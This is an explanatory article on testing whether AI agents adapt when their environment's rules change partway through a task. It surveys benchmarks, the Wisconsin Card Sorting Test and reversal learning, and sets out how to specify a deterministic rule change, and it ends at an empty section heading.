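# Testing whether AI agents adapt when the rules of their environment change mid-task

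## What a mid-task rule change is and why agents are tested on it

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions and observing the results. It might type commands into a computer terminal, call a booking service or move through a game. Its environment is everything it acts on and gets feedback from. A rule is a regularity in the environment that determines what an action does, such as that a certain command deletes a file or a certain key opens a door. A run is one agent's attempt at one test, from start to finish. A mid-task rule change replaces one rule with another during a run, while the goal stays the same.

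Most tests of agents use a stationary environment, where the rules stay the same from the first step to the last. In a non-stationary environment, the rules change over time. Ordinary software is non-stationary over a long enough period. Suppose an agent is entering two hundred invoices into an accounting system by sending it requests. The first ninety go through with the sum in a field named "amount". Then the vendor installs an update that renames the field "gross_total", and the ninety-first request fails. The task is unchanged, but to finish it the agent has to notice that its requests have stopped working, find out that the cause is the field name and not, say, a network fault, and send the remaining invoices in the new form. The first step at which the new rule applies, here the ninety-first invoice, is called the change point.

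### What the agent is told

The change is signposted if the vendor's release notes reach the agent, and unsignposted if the agent has to infer it from the failed request alone. Papers use different terms for this distinction. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models choose actions under hidden rules, calls unsignposted changes "unannounced". *EvoBelief* (2026), a paper on agents that build and revise a model of their world, calls them "silent". *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that work in computer terminals, compares "disclosed" with undisclosed changes.

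Experimenters can also signpost a change in more or less detail. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for simulating non-stationary environments, lets them tell the agent only that something has changed, or also how large the change is. In one example, an agent crossing a frozen lake may be told that the ice has become more slippery but not how slippery. In the accounting case, the less detailed version would be a notice that the interface changed last night. The agent would not have to detect the change itself, but it would still have to work out what was different.

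Readers can't always tell from a paper's own label which kind of change it contains. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) presents a grid game in which conditions shift during play, and it describes the agent as having to detect these shifts. But the event log that the agent reads as it plays can include the entry "ENV SHIFT", and an agent that sees this entry knows that something happened, though not what.

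### Knowing a rule, finding a rule and dropping a rule

An agent can score well on a test because it already knows the rules, either from the instructions or from training, as with the syntax of a common programming language. It can also score well by discovering unfamiliar rules that stay fixed while it looks for them. A mid-task change tests whether it can give up a learned rule that no longer holds, which is a separate ability that card-sorting tests measure in people. An agent that lacks this ability perseverates, meaning that it keeps following the old rule after feedback has shown that the rule no longer works.

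*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether an agent can discover hidden rules. It consists of twenty text games whose rules are new or run against common sense, so that a model cannot rely on its training data. In one of them, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not. The agent receives a goal and a list of valid actions, plays an episode, gets a score and plays again. It plays five episodes of each of fifteen games and ten of each of the five hardest, and goes through the whole sequence three times, starting from scratch each time. The model's weights do not change, so the agent can carry what it learns from one episode to the next only as text. Every episode is identical in half of the games, while in the other half the characters, objects or layout change but the hidden rules stay the same.

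Agents learn in these games. Li and colleagues ran eleven models in the same harness, the software that gives a language model its tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest peak score, 80.1 on a normalised scale, and averaged 61.0 over all its episodes. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most, by 25.2 points between its early and late episodes, although three models had higher peaks. A separate comparison suggests that such gains come from experience. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points when it had no record of earlier episodes and 16.9 when it could reread them in full.

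The comparison with people deserves more caution. The best human players reached a peak of 84.3, higher than any agent. But Li and colleagues had 21 to 30 students play each game and took the highest peak among them, while they averaged each agent's peaks over its few trials. Over all episodes, the same top players averaged 53.5, below Claude Opus 5.5.

Learn2Play Bench does not test what agents do when a correct rule becomes wrong. In one of its games, the agent has to please a series of bosses. Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences again. The rule was fixed, so applying it worked and retesting wasted turns. If the rule had changed between bosses, the agent that retested would have been better placed to notice. In another log, GPT-5 Mini had to choose dishes for a king and kept picking them by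 their position on the menu, whatever the king accepted or refused. This was not perseveration, although it looks similar, because the king's tastes had not changed and the agent had never learned them.

Wang and colleagues' AdaExploreBench tests whether a model can discover a rule and then abandon it when it changes. The model is given a stream of cases from a field such as finance or healthcare and picks one of four actions for each, ordered from mild to strong. A hidden rule links some features of each case to the best action. In the main version, the rule changes partway through: a new feature replaces one that used to matter, and the effect of another feature reverses. In a second version, the rule never changes but everything else is the same, so it tests only discovery. Scores were 6.2% higher on average across eight models without the change, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained the most,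 at 14.7%.

The weakest models gained less than 1%. They had hardly learned the original rule, so changing it could do little harm to their performance. The score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol barely changed either, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model being comparatively good at recognising what had changed and already performing near its level in the unchanging version. A small loss after a rule change is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the agent was doing before it.

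### From change points to language-model agents

The problem predates language models and comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial, error and reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function *P* that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function *R*. Classical theory assumes that *P* and *R* stay the same over time. If rewards are also bounded, there is a best policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and classical algorithms look for such a policy. In a non-stationary environment, where *P* or *R* changes over time, such a policy may not exist, because the best action in a given state may depend on when the agent reaches it.

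Choi, Yeung and Zhang (1999), in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, kept the problem manageable by assuming that the environment is always in one of a few modes. Each mode is an ordinary Markov decision process, the environment moves between modes at random, and the agent cannot see which mode is active. Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, write the moments of change into the model explicitly. Call the change points T₁, T₂ and so on, in order of time. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s* at time *t*, the probability that the next state is *s′* is

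```
P₀(s, a, s′)   while t < T₁
P₁(s, a, s′)   while T₁ ≤ t < T₂
```

and so on for later change points. The reward function switches in the same way, from R₀ to R₁ at T₁. Their everyday case is a traffic light. At rush hour, the same queue of cars and the same length of green light leave a different queue behind than they do at noon.

Padakandla and colleagues explain why Q-learning, a standard method, handles this badly. It keeps a single table of how good each action is in each state. When traffic changes, it overwrites the entries that were right for the quiet hours and has to relearn them when the quiet hours return. Their algorithm monitors states and rewards for signs of a change and stores a separate table for each environment it encounters. In their formulation, the change points are random and hidden from the agent, which suits a controller meant for real streets. Someone comparing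 agents has a reason to fix T₁ in advance, so that all the agents face the same change at the same time.

Experiments in this tradition often use small mazes. One textbook case, reproduced in the course sheet *Worksheet 9* (2019), changes the maze after 1,000 steps. It tests Dyna agents, which Sutton described in 1990. These agents learn a model of the world as they act and use it to plan, and a blocked path makes that model wrong. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) uses a room with a locked door. A yellow key opens the door at first, but from step 5,000,000 only the blue key works, which the agent can learn only by trial and error.

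*EvoBelief* contains nearly the same puzzle for language-model agents, with three keys and a red door. The blue key opens the door in episodes 1 to 20, and the green key opens it in episodes 21 to 40. The red key never works, even though it matches the door's colour.

Language-model agents face almost the same puzzle, but they adapt differently. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent adapts by updating its weights. A language-model agent's weights are usually fixed while it works, so it has to adapt through its context, the text currently available to it. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) attributes the difficulty to old evidence that may no longer hold. In a stationary task, where the rules stay the same, a longer history usually provides more evidence about those rules. After a change, part of the history describes rules that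 no longer apply, and the agent has to decide which part. The agent with the invoices, for example, has ninety successful requests in its context, all using a field name that is now wrong.

### Why evaluators change the rules

The most common reason given for these tests is that people use agents in settings that change. Singh and colleagues point to software, where interfaces, dependencies, configurations and workflows keep changing. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka add mid-task tool updates and human overrides. Run and Ding's list of things that can change includes preferences and safety constraints, which would cover a revised company policy. Data can change too. Padakandla and colleagues mention recommendation systems, where examples with the same kinds of label can come from different sources at different times.

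This is a good argument for testing adaptation in general, but a weaker one for changing the rules during a run, since many updates arrive between tasks. Singh and colleagues' own test alters the terminal before the agent starts, which breaks an expectation the model already had, such as being able to write files to a certain directory. The agent with the invoices, by contrast, has seen the old rule work earlier in the same run and must now discount that evidence.

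Evaluators also worry that fixed tests will stop distinguishing between strong agents. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka expect specialised agents to do well on many fixed tasks soon, so they ask how agents adapt while solving a task. Singh and colleagues' figures give an idea of how far a change can lower a near-perfect score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 97.0% of their 140 easiest terminal tasks in the original form and 74.5% after an undisclosed change. The 97.0% may overstate how easy the original tasks are for strong agents, because a task stayed in the collection only if GPT-5.5 had solved it at least once. The same filter applied to the changed versions, so the fall to 74.5% occurred on tasks that GPT-5.5 had shown it could solve.

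The third argument, that a high score under fixed rules may not predict adaptation, matters most for anyone choosing between agents. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka argue that evaluations that assume a "clean interface", with stable dynamics and reliable tools, often overestimate how ready an agent is for use. Singh and colleagues provide direct evidence. In their tests, GPT-5.4-mini narrowly beat Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but fell well behind it on the changed ones. Ordinary competence still matters a good deal. Mistral-Large-3, the weakest of their seven models on the original tasks, was also the weakest after the change.

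### What a fixed test does better

A test with fixed rules is easier to repeat and interpret. Li and colleagues made deterministic outcomes a design principle of Learn2Play Bench so that researchers could replay a game, compare two agents under identical conditions and find the move where one went wrong. Tests with changing environments often lose some of these advantages. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's main experiment combines hidden rules, shifting conditions, noisy observations and drift in the agent's own abilities. Four of their five models each finished between 34% and 50% of games on the smallest grid, but these results alone don't show how much of the failure came from the shifting conditions. They also tested one difficulty at a time, but ran only five games per condition, too few to measure a modest effect reliably.

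Studies of changing environments are also hard to compare. Keplinger and colleagues observed in 2025 that researchers on stationary problems shared a standard set of environments, the Gymnasium toolkit, while those working on changing ones had none. One group had built its own slippery bridge environment, another had used simulations of diabetes treatment, and a third had altered a familiar pole-balancing task by hand. It is hard to tell which method is better from results in such different set-ups. NS-Gym is meant to fix this by adding changes to the existing Gymnasium environments. It separates the schedule that sets when a parameter changes from the function that sets how it changes. This answers part of the objection, because a change that follows a written schedule is as repeatable as any other feature of a test.

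The objection that the changes are artificial is harder to answer. In the grid game, conditions shift every 25 steps and the agent may be teleported every 50, but few workplaces change on such a regular schedule. Other evaluators have tried to make their changes more realistic. Wang and colleagues restricted their rule changes to ones that make sense in the scenario and had a language model review them for plausibility. Singh and colleagues had a language model judge whether each change could occur in real use, and considered that judgement when selecting tasks. Both procedures rely on a model's judgement of plausibility rather than on records of what changes in deployed systems. Singh and colleagues caution that their results cover recovery from single, curated changes, and do not establish that an agent would adapt reliably to several changes, in very long tasks, or in open-ended use.

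One advantage of artificial changes over realistic ones is that general knowledge is less help in adapting to them. Renamed fields are common in software, and a model may have seen so many in training that it tries the likely new name by habit, without inferring much from the run. But if a door that opened with the blue key starts to need the green one partway through the task, general knowledge won't help the agent, so it has to use feedback to get through.

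## The card-sorting test as a simple model

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which David Grant and Esta Berg described in 1948, is psychologists' best-known test of how people give up a rule that has stopped working. Clinicians still use it, partly because people with damage to the front of the brain tend to do badly on it. Its mid-task rule change is about as simple as possible, so it shows clearly what evaluators can measure and how the measurements go wrong.

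### The test, trial by trial

Four key cards lie on the table, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The examiner hands the player more cards, one at a time, and the player puts each under the key card they think it matches. A card with two red crosses matches the first key card in colour, the second in number and the third in shape. The correct rule uses only one of these attributes. The examiner doesn't say which, and answers each choice only with "right" or "wrong". After a run of right answers, ten in the standard version, the examiner changes the rule without notice.

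The invented sequence below uses a run of five to keep it short. The change point is trial 11.

| Trial | Card | Correct rule | Player sorts by | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two red crosses | colour | number | wrong |
| 2 | three blue triangles | colour | colour | right |
| 3 | one green circle | colour | colour | right |
| 4 | four yellow stars | colour | colour | right |
| 5 | two blue triangles | colour | shape | wrong |
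| 6–10 | five more cards | colour | colour | right each time |
| 11 | four red stars | shape | colour | wrong |
| 12 | one blue cross | shape | colour | wrong |
| 13 | two yellow circles | shape | colour | wrong |
| 14 | three blue stars | shape | number | wrong |
| 15 | four yellow triangles | shape | shape | right |

On trial 5, the player stops sorting by colour even though it has just given three right answers. Psychologists call this a failure to maintain set, where "set" means the rule a person is currently following. On trials 12 and 13, the player makes the opposite mistake, called a perseverative error, and keeps sorting by colour after hearing that it is now wrong. The player could have avoided the mistake on trial 11 only by a lucky guess, because nothing had yet shown that the rule had changed. Trial 14 was also a reasonable attempt, because the player had given up colour and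 happened to try the wrong one of the two remaining rules first.

An evaluator needs to count both how often an agent perseverates, meaning it keeps using a rule that has stopped working, and how often it abandons a rule that still works. An agent that drops its rule after every unexpected result will rarely make the first error, but it will make the second.

### How researchers count the errors

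Studies of language models use the same names for these errors but count them differently. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) counts an error as perseverative when the choice fits the previous rule and not the current one. The player above made three such errors, including the unavoidable one on trial 11. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) counts a choice only if feedback under the current rule has already excluded it, which leaves trials 12 and 13. It also treats a rule as learned after three right answers in a row, so the error on trial 5 is a failure to maintain set. The 2025 paper requires five right answers, so it treats trial 5 as an ordinary error.

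Haznitrama and colleagues also combine learning and switching into a single score. If the rule changes after *c* right answers in a row, and the player needs *gᵢ* trials to get there under rule *i*, the score over *N* rules is

```
S = (1/N) × (c/g₁ + c/g₂ + ... + c/g_N)
```

where a rule that the player never completes adds nothing. The player above took ten trials to complete the colour rule with *c* = 5, and so earns 0.5 for it.

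A perfect score of 1 is not achievable in practice, because each rule change normally causes at least one error, which limits the score for every rule after the first to 5/6. In the easy version, which has six rules in succession, the highest practical score is therefore about 0.86, and reaching it takes luck. If each attribute of a card always points to a different key card, a player who never repeats a rule that feedback has excluded, but has to guess between those that remain, would average about 0.79. A score near 0.8 therefore means almost faultless play.

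### Two opposite conclusions in 2025

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave the test to six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. The models sorted 102 cards described in words and had to reply with the number of an option and nothing else. Each model took the test with 30 combinations of wording and layout. The models sorted between 27% and 44% of the cards correctly, where blind guessing would give 25%. For people, the researchers estimated about 77% from an older study. The models did no better after many trials under a rule than after a few, and their accuracy fell as the conversation grew longer. The researchers concluded that the models had low cognitive flexibility.

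A month later, Hao and colleagues reported flexibility at or above the human level. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 64 cards, with ten repetitions in each of four conditions. The models saw the cards either as pictures or as text, and either answered at once or reasoned step by step first. Thirty people aged 20 to 35 took the same test and completed 4.7 rules on average. With 64 cards and ten right answers per rule, five is the practical maximum. The models completed the following numbers of rules:

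| Model | Pictures, answer at once | Text, answer at once | Pictures, reasoning first | Text, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions. When Hao and colleagues' models had to answer immediately from text, their error counts imply that they sorted 37% to 39% of the cards correctly, well within the range that de Langis and colleagues found. Written reasoning therefore looks like the main cause of the disagreement, since Hao and colleagues changed it while keeping the models and the task the same. A plausible reason is that writing lets a model note which rule has failed and which ones remain before it picks a card.

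de Langis and colleagues left reasoning out on purpose. People take the test under time pressure and answer in about a second, they argue, so it measures automatic control, and a model that deliberates is doing a different task. This is a fair point about comparing models with people. It matters less to someone choosing an agent, who wants to know how it adapts in the mode in which it will work, and that mode usually includes reasoning.

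The studies also differed in when the rule changed. Hao and colleagues changed it only after ten correct answers in a row, so a model had to learn a rule before it was tested on giving that rule up. In the earlier study, the rule changed every 10 to 15 trials, regardless of the model's answers. Between 31% and 50% of the answers in that study matched the previous rule, and the researchers counted these as perseveration. But a model that ignored feedback and always sorted by shape would also make such errors in the block after a shape block. Since the models showed no sign of having learned the rules, these errors are weak evidence about whether they could abandon one.

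The prompts are also a problem. De Langis and colleagues write that they told the models the rule would change, but only one of the three printed prompts includes this warning. The other two only instruct the model to try another rule after a wrong answer. One worked example, meant to show sorting by number, matches two yellow triangles to four green triangles, which is a match by shape. If the models received the example as printed, it was misleading. Prompt wording affected the results. Across the study's five psychological tasks, when Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B differed by at least ten points under one prompt, another prompt reversed their order 16% of the time.

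All nine models in these two studies date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times, so their scores are out of date. The effect of letting a model reason first is still worth knowing, because evaluators have to decide whether to allow it with any newer model.

### Newer models and harder cards

In a study published in March 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models from 2025, all with reasoning. The rule changed only after five right answers in a row. The prompt told the models that a wrong answer meant either a mistake or a new rule, but not when the rule would change. On the easy text version, eight of the ten scored between 0.76 and 0.85. Eleven people averaged 0.82 without a record of earlier trials and 0.86 with one, which is the fairer comparison because the models always had the full record. Careful guessing gives about 0.79, so this version can no longer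 distinguish between the better models.

Some models scored much lower when the cards were shown as pictures instead of text. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 0.79 to 0.35, while people's scores fell by only about 0.03. A model that misreads the cards will draw the wrong conclusion from correct feedback, so a low score on pictures may reflect poor vision more than inflexibility.

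The hard version adds the card's background colour as a fourth possible rule and runs through eight rules instead of six. Most models that had done well on easy text also did well here, but GLM 4.5V, from the Chinese company Z.ai, dropped from 0.77 to 0.31. It found the first rule as quickly as GPT-5 and never abandoned a learned rule that still applied. But in 68% of the trials where feedback had already excluded at least one rule, it chose an excluded rule. This is among the clearest cases of perseveration in these studies. Its successor, GLM 4.6V, scored even lower, at 0.10, for a different reason. On average, it took 63 of the 96 available trials to complete even the first rule.

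Haznitrama and colleagues also varied how often the cards were ambiguous. Suppose the rule has just changed from colour to shape and the next card has two red triangles. The key card with one red triangle matches it in both colour and shape, so a player still sorting by colour hears "right" and learns nothing about the change. In one variant, no cards are ambiguous; in another, only the first card under each new rule is; in a third, every card after the first is. Comparing these variants would be a good way to measure how much unclear feedback delays adaptation, but they report a single set of results for the hard version, so the effect of ambiguity remains unknown.

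### Models that decide without writing

Some recent models are again designed to answer immediately. *S1CogBench* (Hou, November 2026) tests "System One decision models", fast models that choose from a list of permitted options in a single call, without writing any text, so that other software can act on the choice directly. The benchmark gives 24 psychological tasks to seven open models, four of which are System One models, and to a commercial model called Jev.

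On card sorting, the open models were right in 25% to 32% of trials and Jev in 28.5%, while guessing gives 25%. People were right in 50%, far below the 77% in the earlier comparison, probably because the rule changed much more often. Hou's figures come from 75 people who made about 170 choices each, apparently in a version of the test where participants had to complete 41 switches. If they completed them all, each rule lasted about four trials, and people needed one or two of those to find it. Human scores from different versions of the test are therefore not interchangeable.

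The task was solvable in this text form. On 74 decisions from two participants' sessions, Claude 5.5 models that could reason first got 64% to 66% right, while the open models got 19% to 43%. The sample is small, and the two groups of models answered in different ways. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did not benefit from reasoning first. Its score fell from 31.4% when it answered directly to 25.9% when it could write freely first, partly because many of its longer responses contained no valid answer.

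Hou's results also show that a low rate of perseverative errors doesn't always mean a model is flexible. Laya, a very small model, made these errors in 15% of trials, compared with 29% for Llama. But Laya was right only 25.5% of the time, and a player choosing at random would perseverate in 17% of trials. Its error rate was low because it had not learned a rule to persist with. The same thing happened in Hao and colleagues' study. Gemini 1.5 Pro learned almost nothing when it answered immediately from pictures, yet it made fewer perseverative errors than when it reasoned from text and nearly matched people.

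Results also depend on how software turns a model's output into a choice. Minitaur, a version of Llama trained on records of human behaviour, assigns a probability to each card. When it always took the most probable card, it perseverated in 48% of trials and had the highest accuracy of the open models, 34%. When it drew cards at random according to those probabilities, perseveration fell to 17% and accuracy to 27%. Hou also found that the server for another model, CLM, kept only the first 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text, which cut off the end of the input in 66% of the card-sorting calls. Keeping the last 2,048 tokens instead did not lift CLM clearly above chance on any task where it had been at chance before, but an evaluator would have to run that check to find this out.

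### Reversal learning, the two-option version

Reversal learning reduces the problem to two options. One is rewarded more often than the other, and at some point their reward rates swap. The player has to notice the swap but doesn't have to search for a new rule, because there is only one alternative. However, the rewards usually depend on chance. In card sorting, "wrong" proves that the chosen rule doesn't apply, whereas a single failure from an option that is rewarded 80% of the time may just be bad luck. Deciding how many failures should prompt a switch therefore requires probability theory.

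Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used this task to test Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on human choices from 160 psychology experiments and proposed as a stand-in for human participants. For the first 50 trials, option 1 gave a reward 80% of the time and option 2 gave one 20% of the time. The probabilities were then swapped for the next 50 trials without telling the model.

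The researchers compared Centaur with a simple simulated learner, which keeps an estimate *V* of how good each option is. After each choice, it updates the estimate for the chosen option:

```
V ← V + 0.5 × (r − V)
```

Here *r* is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and each result moves the estimate halfway towards *r*. If the learner values option 1 at 0.8 and the option then fails three times in a row, the estimate drops to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. The learner usually picks the option with the higher estimate, but it sometimes picks the other, which lets it discover that option 2 has improved.

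Centaur predicted the simulated learner's next choice well when it could see all the earlier ones. When it made its own choices, it adapted weakly after the swap. In some runs it kept choosing option 1 to the end, and in others it alternated between the two options seemingly at random. Llama 3.1 70B, a general model of the same family and size, was worse at prediction but adapted more like the learner. Namazova and colleagues explain how a model can predict well but adapt weakly. A program that repeats the last choice will predict an adaptive player correctly on nearly every trial except the switch itself, but would never switch on its own. An evaluator therefore has to let the agent make its own choices and see their results. This task compared Centaur with a simulation, so it doesn't show how far Centaur falls short of human adaptation. On card sorting, where Namazova and colleagues did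 have human data, Centaur made substantially more errors of both kinds than people did.

Hou's benchmark includes a similar task, in which the better of two options changes several times during a run. Over ten runs, Jev chose the new best option in 37% of the first five trials after a change and in 85% of trials 15 to 19. Intern-Decision, an open System One model, went from 42% to 91%. Yet both were close to chance on card sorting. The difference suggests that these models can move away from an option that is no longer the better one but cannot work out an unstated rule and apply it to new cards, although the two tasks also differ in how often changes occur. Minitaur chose the same option on all 800 trials. Its probability for that option ranged from 0.56 to 0.93, so the feedback may have affected its estimate, but never enough to change its choice.

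### What card sorting leaves out

Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of this test, since psychologists have written about it for more than seventy years. A model that recognises the test can use those descriptions to predict the rule change and choose which rules to try. To address this, Hao and colleagues disguised the test as a survey of alien planetary systems, replacing shape with orbit type, colour with atmosphere and the number of symbols with the number of moons. The models again did well when they reasoned and badly when they answered at once, which the researchers took as evidence against memorisation. The disguise makes it unlikely that the models were repeating memorised answers, but a model could still have recognised the procedure, because the test kept three attributes, four options and a switch after ten right answers.

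Haznitrama and colleagues also made the task easier by listing in the prompt the attributes that could matter and telling the models that an error might mean a new rule. The agent entering invoices has no such help, since no one gives it three candidate names for the missing field.

Card sorting does not require a long plan. A wrong choice wastes one trial but does not make the next card any harder. In longer work, an agent that follows an outdated rule for twenty steps may have created files or records that later steps rely on, so it must find and repair them as well as switch to the new rule. Other researchers have since adapted the card-sorting idea to agents that use tools, where some of these problems can arise.

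There is little evidence yet that card-sorting scores predict flexibility elsewhere. Haznitrama and colleagues compared their ten models' scores on the hard text version with scores on a test of how well a model performs when the conversation switches to a different task. The correlation was 0.24, which could easily be chance with so few models. They also caution that psychologists validated the card-sorting test on people, and that nobody has established that it measures the same ability in a language model.

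## Defining a deterministic change

A mid-task rule change is deterministic when the evaluator fixes it in advance, so that every agent meets the same new rule and the same trigger brings it in. To write this down, let *T* be the transition rule (*P* in the earlier formulas), *R* the reward rule and *k* the change point. The environment then follows

```
(T, R)     at steps 1, 2, ..., k − 1
(T′, R′)   from step k on
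```

where *T′* differs from *T*, or *R′* from *R*, or both. The evaluator chooses *k*, *T′* and *R′* before the first run and keeps them the same for every agent.

The trigger can be an event instead of a step number. In the standard card-sorting test, the rule changes after ten correct answers in a row, so a fast learner reaches the change after fewer cards than a slow one. The change is still deterministic, because two players who make the same choices reach it on the same card. But a player who never gets ten in a row never reaches the new rule, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand how to count that player's result.

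A deterministic change is different from deterministic feedback, which means that the same action under the same rule always gets the same response. Either can occur without the other:

| | Same response every time | Response partly due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Change fixed in advance** | Standard card sorting | The reversal task of Namazova and colleagues, with its scheduled swap and chance rewards |
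| **Change left to chance** | Card sorting in which a coin toss before each card decides whether the rule changes | The traffic lights of Padakandla and colleagues, where both the change points and the queues vary |

If the change involves chance, agents are harder to compare, because one may get an easier change than another. "Deterministic" describes only the environment, and a language model may well act differently on two runs of the same test.

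### The parcel test

Suppose an agent has to sort 40 parcels, one at a time, into two bays. Red labels go to bay A and blue labels to bay B, and the bay accepts or rejects each parcel. From parcel 21, the bays swap. This description is too short for another team to rebuild the test, because it doesn't say, for instance, whether a rejected parcel comes back for a second try. A full specification would look like this:

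| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get as many parcels accepted as possible |
| Old rule (parcels 1–20) | Bay A accepts only red, bay B only blue |
| New rule (parcels 21–40) | Bay A accepts only blue, bay B only red |
| Trigger | The arrival of parcel 21, whatever has happened before |
| What stays fixed | The goal; the two bays; the order of the labels, with ten red and ten blue in each half; the wording of every message; one attempt per parcel |
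| What the agent sees | The goal, the label of the current parcel, "accepted" or "rejected" after each choice, and the record of all earlier parcels |
| What the agent does not see | Either rule, the change point, or any notice of the change |

Here *k* = 21. The next parcel arrives whichever bay the agent picks, so *T′* = *T* and only the reward rule changes. With 1 for an accepted parcel and 0 for a rejected one:

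```
R(red, A)  = R(blue, B)  = 1      R(red, B)  = R(blue, A)  = 0
R′(red, B) = R′(blue, A) = 1      R′(red, A) = R′(blue, B) = 0
```

The instructions deliberately leave out the old rule. If they included it, an agent that kept putting red parcels in bay A after parcel 21 might be following instructions rather than perseverating, and its score would be the same either way. The agent instead has to learn the old rule from feedback, which should take only a parcel or two.

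### What a change can alter

The parcel test changes the rewards, but an evaluator could change other parts of the environment instead:

| What changes | Example in the parcel test |
|---|---|
| Effects of actions | The commands for the two bays swap, so "send to A" delivers to bay B |
| Rewards | The bays swap the colours they accept |
| Observations | The label scanner starts reporting red as blue and blue as red |
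| Permissions | Bay B starts refusing parcels that lack a supervisor's code |
| Available tools | The command for bay B disappears and a new one replaces it |

These categories describe what the evaluator changed, which the agent may not be able to identify. After any of the first three changes, the agent's usual choices start to fail. The agent can't tell from the feedback alone whether the commands, the bays or the scanner changed, but it doesn't need to, because swapping the bays works in all three cases. A permission or tool change usually leaves a more specific clue, such as an error message or a missing command, and swapping the bays won't fix it.

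A change of goal differs from a change in the environment's rules. If a supervisor tells the agent at parcel 21 to sort by weight from now on, the old behaviour is wrong because the task is different, and the agent has nothing to discover about the bays. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, InterruptBench, which changes the user's goals while the agent is working. Rewards can blur this distinction. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent's goal is to collect reward, so reversing the reward leaves that goal in place, but rewarding misses would contradict the instructions of a language model that has been told to catch a ball.

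A change of state alters a fact but not the rules. If someone moves parcel 30 to another shelf, the agent has to find it again, but red labels still go to bay A. The line between state and rule depends partly on how the evaluator describes the environment. Choi and colleagues' hidden modes, for example, treat the current rule as a part of the state that the agent can't see. In practice, it is useful to ask how many parcels the new information helps with. Finding parcel 30 helps with one parcel, while learning that the bays have swapped helps with every parcel that follows.

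### The same learners under different changes

The type of change can determine which agent looks more adaptable. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested small reinforcement-learning agents, not language models, on Catch, a game of catching a ball with a paddle. One learner used Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search that keeps an internal memory built up during training. A second used Disco103 with that memory frozen before the change, while the agent's weights kept updating. A third used A2C, a standard algorithm designed by people. Each learner played for 87,000 steps before the change and 87,000 after it, with 12 repetitions per condition.

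One change mirrored what the agent saw, so that a ball on the left appeared on the right. Another reversed the reward, so that the agent now had to miss the ball. On Luo's scale, 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play. The table gives the average score over the whole period after the change, then the score at the end:

| Change | Disco103 | Disco103, memory frozen | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.99 |
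| Mirrored view | 0.63, 0.99 | 0.60, 1.00 | 0.24, 0.33 |
| Reversed reward | 0.71, 1.00 | 0.72, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00 |

A2C's ranking depends on which change an evaluator tests. It appears the least adaptable of the three with the mirrored view, but the fastest to adapt with the reversed reward, where all three ended near a perfect score. In both cases, the gaps between A2C and the other two are much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

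The scores don't measure how much the two changes differ in difficulty. In the original game, a catch earns 1 and a miss earns −1. Random play averages −0.75, so it catches the ball about one time in eight. Once misses earn the reward, it succeeds about seven times in eight. If zero on the scale is still random play's score in the original game, random play after the reversal would score about 0.86, not far below A2C's average. The ranking of the learners within each row is more reliable, because they all played the same game and were scored on the same scale.

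Luo also swapped the effects of the left and right commands. In Catch, this requires the same correction as the mirrored view, because in both cases the agent has to choose the opposite direction from the one it learned. Disco103 averaged 0.56 after this change, fairly close to its 0.63 with the mirrored view. This is a rough comparison between separate sets of runs, but it fits the idea that what an agent has to relearn matters more than which part of the environment the evaluator changed.

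The specification should also cover what the agent carries across the change point. Luo compared Disco103 with DQN, an algorithm that stores past moves and keeps learning from samples of them. After the left and right commands swapped, Disco103 averaged 0.56. DQN averaged 0.05 when it could store 100,000 moves, and its store still contained some moves from before the change when the run ended. It averaged 0.66 when it could store 28,672 moves, the same capacity as Disco103, and 0.88 when Luo emptied the store at the change point. Whether Disco103 beat DQN therefore depended on how much old experience DQN kept. A language-model agent has a similar problem when its context is full of examples of the old rule. Evaluators should give the agents they compare the same access to their history, or report the difference.

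### Changes made by hand and by program

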